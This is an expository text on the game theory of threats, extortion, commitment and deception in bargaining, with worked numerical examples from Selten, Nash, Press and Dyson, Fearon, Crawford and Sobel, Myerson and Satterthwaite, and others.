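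Schwarz and Sonin use the same reasoning to argue that a manager who can impose small penalties gets more effort from workers than one who can only fire them. They also argue that conventional forces can be better than nuclear weapons at extracting concessions, because a state can use conventional forces a little at a time. These examples are illustrations, and the model has limits that make it hard to test. The blackmailer must be able to repeat the harm with no known end. If the number of repetitions were fixed, backward induction from the last one would leave the blackmailer with nothing. The model also has many other equilibria. In one, the victim never pays and the blackmailer never acts. In another, the blackmailer has to run the risk every five years to remain credible. The model therefore shows only that an uncommitted blackmailer can succeed.

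### Reputation across many targets

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1978) showed that it is hard to justify carrying out a threat against one target to influence the others. The motive seems simpler than with a single target, since burning one shed might persuade all the other neighbours to pay. In Selten's example, a chain store has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain gets 5 and the rival gets 1. If the rival enters, both get 2 if the chain tolerates it and 0 if the chain starts a price war.

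In the twentieth town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it tolerates the rival there. The rival foresees this and enters. Nothing that happens in the nineteenth town can change that, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same argument applies back to the first town, so the chain never fights. Selten accepted the logic but did not find it a convincing guide to behaviour. He expected a real chain to fight the early rivals and the others to stay out.

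In 1982, two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a small doubt among targets can restore the value of a reputation. Their reasoning also applies to the shed. Suppose the man threatens a series of neighbours, each of whom sees what happened to the earlier ones, and there is a small probability r that he is committed to burning the shed of anyone who refuses. The last neighbour pays only if r is above the critical risk of 0.4.

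Suppose that r is below 0.4 when the man threatens the second-to-last neighbour. If she refuses, he might burn her shed even if he is uncommitted, so as to seem committed. If he were certain to do this, the last neighbour would learn nothing from a fire and would refuse too, and he would have wasted $1,000. In equilibrium, an uncommitted man burns the shed just often enough that a fire raises the last neighbour's estimate to exactly 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a fire must then be r divided by 0.4, or 2.5 times r. The second-to-last neighbour pays if this exceeds the critical risk of 0.4, which happens when she thinks there is more than a 16 per cent chance that he is committed.

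Each additional neighbour multiplies the threshold by 0.4. With five neighbours still to come, the next in line pays if r is above about 1 per cent, and with ten, if r is above about 0.01 per cent. An uncommitted man can therefore collect from the early neighbours without setting a fire, although his bluff may fail as the series nears its end. This works only if the neighbours learn what happened to the others. If refusals stay secret, each neighbour is in the same position as the last one.

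### The promise to stop

For a threat to work, the target must also believe that paying will help. Schelling pointed out that a threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy an enemy who complies. Let q be the probability that the man burns the shed even after his neighbour has paid. Paying then costs her 4 + 10q on average, and refusing costs 10p, so she should pay only if p exceeds q by more than 0.4. Even if he is certain to burn the shed when she refuses, she should refuse if she thinks the chance that he will burn it after she pays is more than 60 per cent.

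When the threatener wants money, the target may worry more about another demand. After the first $4,000, the shed is still worth $10,000 and the man still has his matches, so the reasoning that justified the first payment justifies a second. Three payments would cost the neighbour $12,000, more than the shed is worth to her. If she foresees this, she refuses at the start. A committed threatener would earn $4,000 if he could also bind himself to ask only once, but otherwise he might earn nothing. Blackmailers in the legal sense have a particular problem because a victim who buys a set of photographs cannot check that there are no other copies, whereas a kidnapper gives up the hostage.

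Paying in instalments is a partial solution. Schwarz and Sonin also study an aggressor who would gain from a war. A single large payment does not buy off such an aggressor, who would gain just as much from attacking afterwards. In a legendary exception they mention, the citizens of Rome gave Attila all their gold, which left him less reason to conquer the city. A continuing stream of payments works better because the aggressor would lose the future payments by attacking. The victim keeps paying if the payments cost less than a war and it expects a war if it reduces them. Some medieval cities paid their stronger neighbours every year on this basis.

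This arrangement can break down if the payments make the aggressor stronger. The aggressor then demands more, and a victim that expects the demands to become unbearable may prefer to fight at once.

### Extortion built into a strategy

Some threats consist only of a pattern of behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. When the game is repeated, players can reward and punish each other. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, found that one player can use these rewards and punishments to enforce an unequal split of the gains.

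In one of their examples, the extortioner's choice depends only on the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 1. Over a long game, these probabilities guarantee that the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times the other player's, whatever the other player does. If the other player always defects, both average 1. If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and the averages are about 3.73 for the extortioner and 1.91 for the other player. Someone who adjusts their play only to raise their own payoff will therefore learn to cooperate fully and accept the smaller share.

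Whether this counts as extortion in the sense used so far depends on the default. The other player gains compared with mutual defection, so the strategy resembles a hard bargain, but loses compared with mutual cooperation at 3 each. The strategy works only if the extortioner sticks to it. Press and Dyson noted that an opponent who understands the strategy can refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers better terms, which turns the game into a contest over who gives in. If both players adopt the strategy, neither can get more than 1.

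People resist extortion to some extent. *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) describes an experiment in which volunteers played against either extortionate or generous computer programs. The extortionate programs outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous programs, because people refused to cooperate fully with them, even though this lowered their own earnings. *Extortion Can Outperform Generosity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) found that extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the games were much longer and participants knew they were playing a computer. People eventually cooperated about as much with the extortionate programs as with the generous ones, probably because there is little point in punishing an opponent that cannot take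 offence or learn from it.

### Threatening to reward someone else

Commitment can also make extortion possible in a game played only once. In *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025) describe an extortioner who demands a fee from one player, the target, and threatens to pay another player to take an action that harms the target if the target refuses. The target accepts or declines before the game begins. If the target accepts, the fee is subtracted from the target's payoffs and nobody's incentives change. If the target declines, the promised reward is added to the other player's payoff from the harmful action.

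Suppose two cafés on the same street must each decide whether to keep or cut its prices. The table shows their profits in thousands of dollars, with the target's first.

| | Rival keeps prices | Rival cuts prices |
|---|---|---|
| Target keeps prices | (10, 5) | (2, 4) |
| Target cuts prices | (8, 3) | (4, 2) |

The rival earns 1 more by keeping its prices than by cutting them, whatever the target does, so both keep their prices and the target gets 10. An outsider now demands a fee of 5 from the target and commits to paying the rival 2 for cutting its prices if the target refuses. With that reward, the rival would get 6 by cutting and 5 by keeping if the target keeps its prices, and 4 by cutting and 3 by keeping if the target cuts. The rival would therefore cut, the target's best response would be to cut too, and the target would get 4. Paying the fee leaves the target with 5, so it pays,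 and the outsider never has to pay the rival. The target would pay any fee below 6, and any reward above 1 would change the rival's choice.

Ramírez and colleagues call this non-coercive because the outsider promises a reward and not a punishment. To the target, it is still extortion, since the target gets less than 10 whether it pays or refuses. The scheme also has the weakness that Ellsberg identified in ordinary threats. If the target refuses, the outsider loses 2 and gains nothing, so the scheme depends on a binding commitment. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that smart contracts, programs that make payments automatically on a blockchain, could provide one.

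A target that can also make binding promises can counter the threat. In this example, it could offer the rival slightly more than 1 to keep its prices, which is much cheaper than the fee. The outsider could try to prevent this by promising the rival more than 7, since matching that would cost the target more than the 6 it stands to lose. The outsider would have to pay this larger sum only if the target refused to give in.

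## How threats shift a deal, and why they are sometimes carried out

A threat can change the terms of a deal even if nobody carries it out. The man with the matches named a sum, and his neighbour could only pay or refuse. In most negotiations the two sides can bargain over the sum, and a believable threat affects the terms because it changes what each side would have if the talks failed.

### How the disagreement point sets the terms

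Nash's rule for Bill and Jack chose the swap with the largest product of gains, and it measures those gains from the disagreement point. If the parties would get d1 and d2 without a deal, the rule picks the deal, with payoffs u1 and u2, that makes (u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2) as large as possible. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution. Nash showed that no other rule meets four conditions together:

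- the parties leave no joint gain unused;
- parties in identical positions get the same;
- changing the unit or the zero of one party's payoffs makes no difference to the deal;
- removing deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the one they choose.

Suppose two business partners have 10 to divide and can pay each other in money, so that u1 and u2 always add up to 10. The product is then largest when both gain equally, which gives the first partner

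u1 = (10 + d1 − d2) / 2.

If both partners would get nothing without a deal, each gets 5. Now suppose the first partner can believably threaten to do something that, if there is no deal, leaves it with d1 = −1 and the other partner with d2 = −6. Failure would then leave them with a combined −7, so a deal makes them better off by 17 in total. Each gains half of that, 8.5, so the first partner ends up with 7.5 and the second with 2.5.

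The first partner's extra 2.5 is half the difference between the harm to the other partner and the harm to itself. A threat therefore increases its maker's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other partner more than the maker. A threat that would harm each partner by 6 would leave the split at 5 each.

Usually both parties have threats to choose from. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to such cases with a two-stage model. First, each party declares what it will do if the talks fail, which determines their disagreement payoffs, d1 and d2. Then they cooperate fully and, where money can change hands, choose the plan with the largest total payoff and share the gain over d1 and d2 equally. The parties have no common interest in the first stage, because only the difference d1 − d2 affects the final split. The first party picks its threat to make this difference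 as large as possible, and the second tries to make it as small as possible.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give an example in which one player can either take part or wreck everything. If she takes part, the other player chooses between payoffs of (1, 5) and (2, 4), with hers first. If she wrecks it, both get 0. Without a deal, she would take part, because 1 is better than 0, and he would choose (1, 5). In Nash's model, she threatens to wreck it, which would make the difference between their payoffs 0, so they split the total of 6 equally. He pays her 2 not to wreck it, even though she would not have done so without a deal. If wrecking it left her with −1 instead of 0, the split would be 2.5 for her and 3.5 for him.

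By Selten's standard, her threat is empty and should not affect the outcome. In Nash's model it does affect the outcome, because the model assumes that the parties must do what they declared. The model therefore describes how much a threat is worth once the threatener has found a way to commit to it. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to parties who can sign contracts and deal with each other indefinitely, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there.

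### Why the power to harm is worth buying

In the partners' negotiation, a side gains half a unit for each extra unit of harm it can threaten to inflict. That gives both sides a reason to spend money on becoming more dangerous. Suppose either partner can buy the threat described above for 1. The table shows each partner's payoff after subtracting the price of any threat they bought, with the first partner's payoff listed first.

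| | Second partner does not arm | Second partner arms |
|---|---|---|
| First partner does not arm | (5, 5) | (2.5, 6.5) |
| First partner arms | (6.5, 2.5) | (4, 4) |

Each does better by arming, whatever the other does. Once both have armed, their threats cancel out and they split the 10 equally, but each has spent 1 on arming. No harm occurs, and an observer who saw only the negotiation might conclude that the threats had made no difference.

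Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, an earlier version of the same work, calculate what such power could be worth to an official. In their example, a large number of people can produce something only if a regulator approves. The regulator contributes nothing else, but the power to refuse is worth about 25 per cent of total output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42 per cent. If approval from either one is enough, they are together worth only 8.5 per cent, because neither can do much damage alone.

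Punishing officials for unjustified refusals also reduces the value of the threat. If the expected punishment equals a fraction c of the lost output, the regulator's share is multiplied by (1 − c)². An expected punishment worth half the lost output would therefore cut that share from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent. These figures measure the temptation to demand bribes under Nash's assumptions, and real officials may collect much less. Still, the figures suggest that a second route to approval can be an effective defence.

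### Bargaining rules that do not reward threats

If everyone divided gains by a rule that ignored threats, nobody would profit from preparing them. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, from a 2022 series on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, looks for such a rule. It traces the difficulty to the contest in Nash's first stage, where each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's.

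The obvious remedy is to assume that each side would do what is best for itself if the talks failed, and to split equally whatever a deal would gain them over that outcome. This works for the man who threatens to sink his neighbour's boat. Sinking it would cost him his last $1,000, so without a deal he would leave it alone. They therefore have nothing to bargain over, and she pays him nothing.

But the remedy is unstable when a party is nearly indifferent. Suppose the man owns the boat, has no use for it, and could give it to a neighbour who values it at $11,000. If he very slightly prefers to keep it, she starts with nothing and he gets $5,500 for it, but if he very slightly prefers to give it away, she starts with the boat and he gets nothing. The same instability affects threats, because someone who came to enjoy sinking boats just enough to cover the cost could suddenly charge a great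 deal for not doing it.

The same series proposed another rule, the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". In its simplest case, only one party can act and the other can only pay. The party who acts gets as much as it could have had by doing what was best for itself, plus a token amount, and the other party gets the rest. The man who threatens to sink his neighbour's boat could have kept his $1,000, so he keeps that and she keeps the boat, which is worth $10,000 to her. Nash's model would instead split the $11,000 total equally, giving each of them $5,500. If sinking the boat were worth $1,100 to him after expenses, the ROSE value would have her pay him about $100 to leave it alone.

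In the simple case, five assumptions are enough to imply this answer. First, neither party gets less than it could secure alone. Second, the parties leave no joint gain unused. Third, duplicate options make no difference. Fourth, the party who acts is never worse off for having more options. Fifth, giving that party a way to destroy the other's payoff without reducing its own does not change the outcome.

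When both parties can act, an imagined coin toss decides who moves first. The first party chooses the action that leaves the largest gap between the highest total the two could then reach and the most the second party could then get by acting only for itself. The first party receives this gap, and the second receives the rest of the best total they could have reached together. The ROSE value is the average over the two orders. A weapon that destroys 6 of the second party's payoff, whatever the second party does, lowers both amounts by 6, so the gap stays the same and the first party gains nothing by using it.

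The two rules can be compared on the partners' 10, if neither partner can pay anything beyond its share of that sum.

| Payoffs without a deal | Nash's rule | ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| (4, 0) | 7 and 3 | 7 and 3 |
| (−1, −6) | 7.5 and 2.5 | 5 and 5 |

Under both rules, a partner with a good alternative gets a better deal. In the second row, the first partner can get 4 without a deal, so the second can never ask for more than 6. The rules differ when a partner's alternative is worse than giving in completely. In the third row, each partner could demand at most the whole 10, as in the first row, so the threat doesn't change the deal under ROSE.

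This protection has drawbacks. If the boat's owner can only keep it or hand it over, ROSE lets his neighbour have it for a cent. The owner gets an even share if the model counts naming a price as one of his possible moves, so the result depends on a modelling choice that has little to do with fairness. More generally, no party receives more than the best payoff it could have had without being paid, however much it does for others. If the parties cannot transfer payoffs freely, there may also be several ROSE outcomes, and they would have to bargain over which to use.

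ROSE does not remove every threat either. It blocks harm that falls on the target whatever the target does, but a party who moves first may be able to attach harm only to the responses it dislikes. Such threats still benefit the threatener, but the amount depends on what the threatener could gain, not on how much the target would suffer. If a new threat would gain the threatener 10 and harm the target by 100, the target would give up about 10. There is also no proof that self-interested parties would adopt the rule. A target who follows it will suffer the harm if the threatener does not follow it and is committed to the threat.

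Ray and Vohra (2024) draw a related distinction for bargaining among several parties, where some may threaten to leave and make their own deal. Their solution keeps Nash's product of gains but treats what such a group could get by leaving as a constraint on the agreement, not as the baseline for measuring gains. Threatening to leave therefore doesn't help a group that already gets more than it could by leaving.

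### When both sides commit at once

In all these models, the parties reach a deal and nobody carries out a threat. This can fail when both sides have already committed themselves, as when Schelling's correspondents each sign a binding offer before either letter arrives. He pointed out that each correspondent must allow for the chance that the other has signed or soon will.

Suppose the partners are dividing their 10 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Without commitments, they would settle on 5 each. Each can commit to accepting no less than 6, without first seeing what the other has done.

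| | Second partner waits | Second partner commits to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First partner waits | (5, 5) | (4, 6) |
| First partner commits to 6 | (6, 4) | (0, 0) |

A partner that commits gains 1 if the other waits but loses 4 if the other also commits, since it could have had 4 by waiting. Committing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the other commits is below 20 per cent. In two equilibria, one partner commits and the other waits. In a third, each commits with a probability of 20 per cent. Both then commit 4 per cent of the time, which makes the deal collapse, and each gets 4.8 on average, less than if neither had been able to commit.

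Real commitments may also fail to hold. Schelling noted that neither party may be sure how strong a commitment is. Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) models this uncertainty by having bargainers decide whether to attempt a commitment before they learn how hard it will be to back down. In the partners' case, suppose that an attempt holds 15 per cent of the time, and that a partner whose attempt fails can bargain as if it had never made one. Each partner should now attempt a commitment even if the other is certain to do so, because 15 per cent is below the threshold of 20. Both attempts hold about 2 per cent of the time, so both partners end up slightly worse off on average than if neither had tried, but neither would gain by holding back alone.

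Committing becomes more attractive when both sides demand more. If both demand 9, a side that commits gains 4 when the other is free to give way and loses only 1 when the other is also committed, because giving in would have brought it just 1. The threshold therefore rises to 80 per cent, and committing is worthwhile as long as the chance that the other side is committed is below that. If both demand everything, a side facing a committed opponent loses nothing by committing too.

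Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008) that a small doubt about whether commitments will hold can cause more conflict than certainty that they will. In their model, attempting a commitment costs a small amount. If attempts always hold, one possible outcome is that one side commits and takes everything while the other avoids the cost of trying. If attempts hold only with some probability q below 1, this peaceful outcome disappears, since the other side now has a chance of taking the whole sum if it tries and its rival's commitment fails. Both sides therefore attempt to commit, and they end in conflict with probability q². If attempts hold 90 per cent of the time, the deal collapses 81 per cent of the time.

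The danger of a collision can also restrain people. Suppose that if both partners commit to 6, each also carries out the earlier threat, losing 1 and making the other lose 6. Each then ends up with −7 instead of 0. Committing still gains a partner 1 if the other waits, but it loses 11 if the other commits, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of the other committing is below about 8 per cent. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, studies a model in which each side chooses how tough to be and more toughness always brings a greater risk of breakdown. In it, evenly matched bargainers end up with equal shares, and a bargainer who is more afraid of risk gets less. Ellingsen and Miettinen's model lacks this restraint because a bargainer who yields to a committed rival gets nothing anyway.

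Myerson shows that when a fight does little harm, two people may fight over an asset so often that neither gains from it on average. In the example, each person can claim an asset worth 99 or defer to the other, and if both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each claims with a probability of 99 per cent, so they fight about 98 per cent of the time. In other equilibria, everybody expects one particular person to claim and the other to defer. Myerson interprets such an expectation as ownership. Even people who care nothing for justice would then respect a shared idea of who is entitled to what, because claiming against it would start a fight.

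Conflict can also occur without rival commitments if one side cannot see clearly what the other has taken. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022), one player claims some resources and the other, who observes the claim imperfectly, accepts or contests it. They sometimes fight even though each knows exactly what the other wants. A responder who never contested would invite ever larger claims, so it has to contest some, and the risk of conflict grows as it observes the claims less accurately. If the two deal with each other repeatedly, they can avoid conflict when both see the same evidence about each claim, but deterring excessive claims may be impossible when only the responder sees it.

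### When one side cannot tell how determined the other is

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides value. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 10, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and fighting costs each of them 1. Each can then expect to gain 4 from a war, or 8 between them, so both would be better off with any peaceful split of the 10 that gives each more than 4. If they fight anyway, something must explain why they didn't agree on such a split.

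Private information about resolve is one such reason. Suppose the first state can make a single final demand, and the second state's cost of fighting is either 1 or 4. Only the second state knows which. A war is worth 4 to a resolute opponent, whose cost is 1, and 1 to a reluctant opponent, whose cost is 4. The first state can demand 6, which either type would accept, or 9, which only the reluctant type would accept. If it demands 9 from a resolute opponent, they fight a war that is worth 4 to the first state.

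Let w be the probability that the opponent is reluctant. Demanding 9 gives the first state 9w + 4(1 − w) on average, which is more than 6 when w is above 0.4. At even odds, it expects 6.5 from the larger demand, so it takes the risk, and half the time there is a war. The resolute state's threat to fight was credible because it preferred war to receiving only 1, but the first state could not tell which type it was facing.

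A resolute state would like to show that it is resolute and receive 4. But a reluctant state would gain 3 by passing for a resolute one, so merely claiming to be resolute proves little. Mobilising an army is more convincing if a reluctant state would not dare to do it, but mobilising may also make war more likely.

Fearon considered two other explanations that do not need private information. One is that the disputed object may be impossible to divide. He found this less convincing as a general explanation, since the parties can often compensate each other with money or other concessions. The other is that one side may be unable to commit to a peaceful agreement. If the first state is becoming stronger, it will be able to demand more later, whatever it promises today. The second state may then prefer to fight while its chances are still even, although both would be better off with a lasting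 agreement on today's terms.

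## When lying about one's position pays

A reluctant state in Fearon's example would gain by passing for a resolute one, just as a house buyer would gain if the seller believed he could not pay more than $16,000. Each has a reason to deceive, and the listener knows it. A lie helps only if the listener gives it some weight and it does not make the liar lose a deal they wanted.

### Lies, half-truths, silence and bluffs

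A person lies by asserting something they believe to be false in order to make someone else believe it. A seller who knows that her roof leaks is lying if she says it is sound. She could create the same belief with a true statement, by saying that a roofer repaired it last spring and leaving out that the repair failed. She could also conceal the leak by saying nothing and hoping that the buyer visits on a dry day. A buyer can bluff without words by putting on his coat and walking to the door, meaning to turn back.

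The subject of the deception also matters. The leak is a fact about the house, and a surveyor could find it. "I can't take less than $19,000" is a claim about the seller's limit. No surveyor can inspect that, and the buyer will probably never learn it, even after the sale. "If you don't sign today, I'll sell to someone else" is a claim about an intention, which the seller can still change.

Some lies about facts, such as the usual example of an invented rival offer, work by changing what the other side believes about the liar's limit. In the partners' negotiation over 10, a partner who convincingly claims an alternative worth 4 would gain 2 under Nash's rule, the same as if the alternative were real. The lie has to be modest, because if a partner claims an alternative worth 11, the other has no reason to keep talking.

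### When words alone are believable

Cheap talk consists of statements that anyone can make without penalty, that nobody can verify and that bind nobody. Most of what people say while haggling is cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when a listener should believe it, using the example of a job applicant, Sally. She knows whether her ability is high or low, and her employer wants to give her a demanding job if it is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally would be bored in a job that was too easy and miserable in one that was too hard, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors it closely, she wants it whatever her ability. She would then claim high ability in either case, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

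Cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores it. If the employer ignores what Sally says, she may as well talk nonsense, and if she talks nonsense, the employer is right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin consider this an absurd prediction when she has no reason to lie. They think people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

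Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied speakers whose interests partly match the listener's. In a standard version of their model, Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The employer wants her job's difficulty to equal her ability. Sally wants it to be 0.1 higher because harder jobs pay more, but she does not want a job far beyond her. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual difficulty and the difficulty it prefers.

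Sally cannot credibly state her exact ability. If the employer believed her figure, she would add 0.1. If the employer subtracted 0.1 to correct for that, she would add 0.2. But a vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the employer takes "low" to mean an ability below 0.3 and "high" to mean anything above, and sets the difficulty at the middle of the range she names, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". With an ability of 0.25, Sally would like a difficulty of 0.35. The only way she can exaggerate is to say "high", but 0.65 is further from what she wants than 0.15 is, so she truthfully says "low". With an ability of exactly 0.3, she would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so she does not mind which she says.

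If the cut were at 0.5, the employer would respond with 0.25 or 0.75. Sally with an ability of 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so she would say "high". To remove this temptation, "high" has to cover a wider range than "low", which makes it less informative. In general, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 satisfy this. Three ranges would add up to more than 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long, so Sally can use at most two messages.

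By the same arithmetic, communication breaks down as interests diverge. With a bias of 0.05, each range needs to be only 0.2 wider than the last, so three messages fit. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the second range would have to take up the whole scale, so nothing Sally says carries any information.

Sally's temptation to exaggerate hurts her as well as the employer, because it prevents her from communicating more precisely. The employer's average squared error is about 0.083 without any communication and about 0.031 with two messages. Before Sally knows her own ability, her expected loss is always the employer's plus 0.01, so she too would gain from more precise communication.

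Every buyer haggling over a price wants the seller to think that his limit is low, which gives the seller reason to doubt what he says. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, found that talk can still convey information if it affects whether the parties go on to negotiate at all. In their model, each party can say at the start whether it is keen. A party that sounds keen gets a worse price but is more likely to reach serious bargaining.

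Suppose a buyer who says he is keen on a house is sure to meet the seller and pays $18,000. If he says he is not keen, he pays only $16,000 when they meet, but half the time the seller is not keen either and they never meet. A buyer who values the house at $22,000 gains $4,000 by saying he is keen and an average of $3,000 by saying he is not. A buyer who values it at $19,000 gains $1,000 and an average of $1,500. Buyers who value it above $20,000 therefore say they are keen and the rest do not, so the seller learns something about the buyer's valuation from a statement that anyone can make and nobody can check.

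### What misstated values cost

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) analyses what happens when each side states a price strategically. The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise they don't trade. Suppose they are bargaining over a car that is worth v to the buyer and c to the seller, in units of $10,000. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each side knows only its own.

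If both offered their true values, they would trade whenever v exceeded c. But honesty would not last, because a buyer facing an honest seller expects to gain more by offering less than his value. If his value is 0.8, he expects to gain 0.16 by offering 0.8 and about 0.21 by offering 0.53. The lower offer loses him some trades, but he pays less in the rest.

The seller has the same reason to overstate, and each must allow for what the other is doing. In the equilibrium that economists usually study, the offers are

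buyer's offer = 2v/3 + 1/12

seller's offer = 2c/3 + 1/4.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information* derives these formulas by weighing two effects of a slightly higher offer. The buyer can trade with a few more sellers, gaining the difference between his value and his offer from each. But he also pays half of the increase to every seller he would have traded with anyway. These effects cancel out at his best offer, which is two thirds of his value plus one third of the lowest price any seller would ask. That lowest price is 1/4, so the second term is 1/12.

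With these offers, the parties trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Suppose the car is worth 0.8 to the buyer and 0.6 to the seller. The buyer offers about 0.617 and the seller asks 0.65, so there is no sale. If both had made honest offers, the car would have sold for 0.7 and each would have gained 0.1, or $1,000.

Neither the buyer nor the seller has been fooled. A seller who saw the offer of 0.617 and knew the formula could work out that the car was worth 0.8 to the buyer, but by then the rules would have ended the bargaining. The buyer has lied only if he also said that 0.617 was the most he could pay, because an offer is not an assertion. The loss comes from misstatement that both sides expect, and either side would do worse if it alone stopped.

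A sale would benefit both parties half the time, but it happens only 28 per cent of the time, so nearly half of the worthwhile deals fail. These are the deals with the least to gain, so the parties lose a smaller share of the possible gain, roughly 16 per cent. Their expected gain is 9/64 (about 0.141), against a possible 1/6 (about 0.167).

A fixed price would remove the reason to lie. If the price had to be 0.5, neither the buyer nor the seller would have a reason to refuse a trade that benefited them. But they would then trade only if v was above 0.5 and c below it, and the expected gain would fall to 0.125. The buyer at 0.8 and the seller at 0.6 would still not trade.

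### Why no bargaining procedure solves the problem

More rounds of offers or a clever mediator might seem likely to rescue the lost deals. The impossibility result that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved rules this out. It has five conditions:

- each side knows its own value but not the other's, and learning one value would say nothing about the other;
- each value can lie anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap;
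- the parties care only about their average gain and do not mind risk;
- either can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part;
- nobody else puts in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the parties trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The proof covers every bargaining procedure at once by using what economists call the revelation principle. In any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both sides for their values and then make the moves that each would have made. If one side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by playing the original game differently, so the original plans would not have been an equilibrium. The proof therefore needs to consider only procedures in which both sides report honestly.

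In one such procedure, when the buyer reports more than the seller, the mediator charges the buyer the seller's figure and pays the seller the buyer's figure. Lying can change whether the sale takes place but not the price the liar pays or receives, so both report honestly. If the buyer values the good at 0.8 and the seller values it at 0.6, the buyer pays 0.6, the seller receives 0.8, and someone else has to supply the missing 0.2. The shortfall averages 1/6, equal to the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure that gets honest reports and secures every worthwhile sale can work with a smaller average subsidy.

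They also showed that when values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, no unsubsidised procedure does better than the sealed offers described above. The 16 per cent loss is therefore unavoidable without a subsidy when self-interested people bargain with private information.

Fully efficient trade is possible under some conditions. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 secures every worthwhile sale, because the only worthwhile sale is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3. Myerson and Satterthwaite give this example and add that it fails if there is even a small chance of values in between. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that fully efficient trade also becomes possible if the parties dislike risk enough. A cautious buyer is less willing to risk losing a good purchase for a slightly lower price.

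### What makes honesty pay

Speakers sometimes have evidence for their claims. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Suppose a house is equally likely to be in poor, fair or good condition, and so worth $16,000, $18,000 or $20,000 to the buyer. The seller has a surveyor's report that she can withhold but cannot forge. If no seller showed her report, the buyer would pay the average of $18,000, so a seller with a good report would show it. The buyer would then pay a silent seller only $17,000, so a seller with a fair report would show hers too. After that, only a seller with a poor report would stay silent, so her silence would conceal nothing from the buyer.

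This reasoning fails if some sellers have no report. Suppose half of them have none and the buyer cannot tell which. A seller with a good or fair report still shows it. A silent seller might be hiding a poor report or have none, and her house is worth $17,500 on average. A seller with a poor report now gains $1,500 by hiding it.

The worst price a party would accept is harder to prove than a physical fact such as the condition of a roof. A buyer can show a bank statement to prove how much money he has, but it doesn't prove how much he wants the house. A party may also fear that the other side will exploit whatever it learns. Programs that disclose information only on agreed conditions might prevent that.

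Silence is also safer when the speaker has no proof to offer. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells the employer, it hires her for that task, which is worth 5 to the employer and 2 to her. If she says nothing, hiring her for a random task is worth only 1.5 to the employer on average, so it hires her as a manager who will choose the task herself, which is worth 3 to each of them. By keeping quiet, Sally gets 1 more than she would by speaking, and the employer gets 2 less.

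Many people also dislike lying or fear being caught, but they may still lie. Suppose a woman selling a car tells the buyer how much she has spent on repairs, and each extra $100 the buyer believes she spent raises the price by $50. A lie of $100 troubles her as much as losing $10, a lie of $200 as much as losing $40, and a lie of $300 as much as losing $90. She does best by exaggerating by $250. If every seller is like her, buyers learn to subtract $250 from whatever they hear. She still has to exaggerate, because a buyer would subtract $250 from an honest figure too. In Kartik's model, speakers inflate their claims in this way, and those near the top of the scale all make the same claim because they have no room left to exaggerate.

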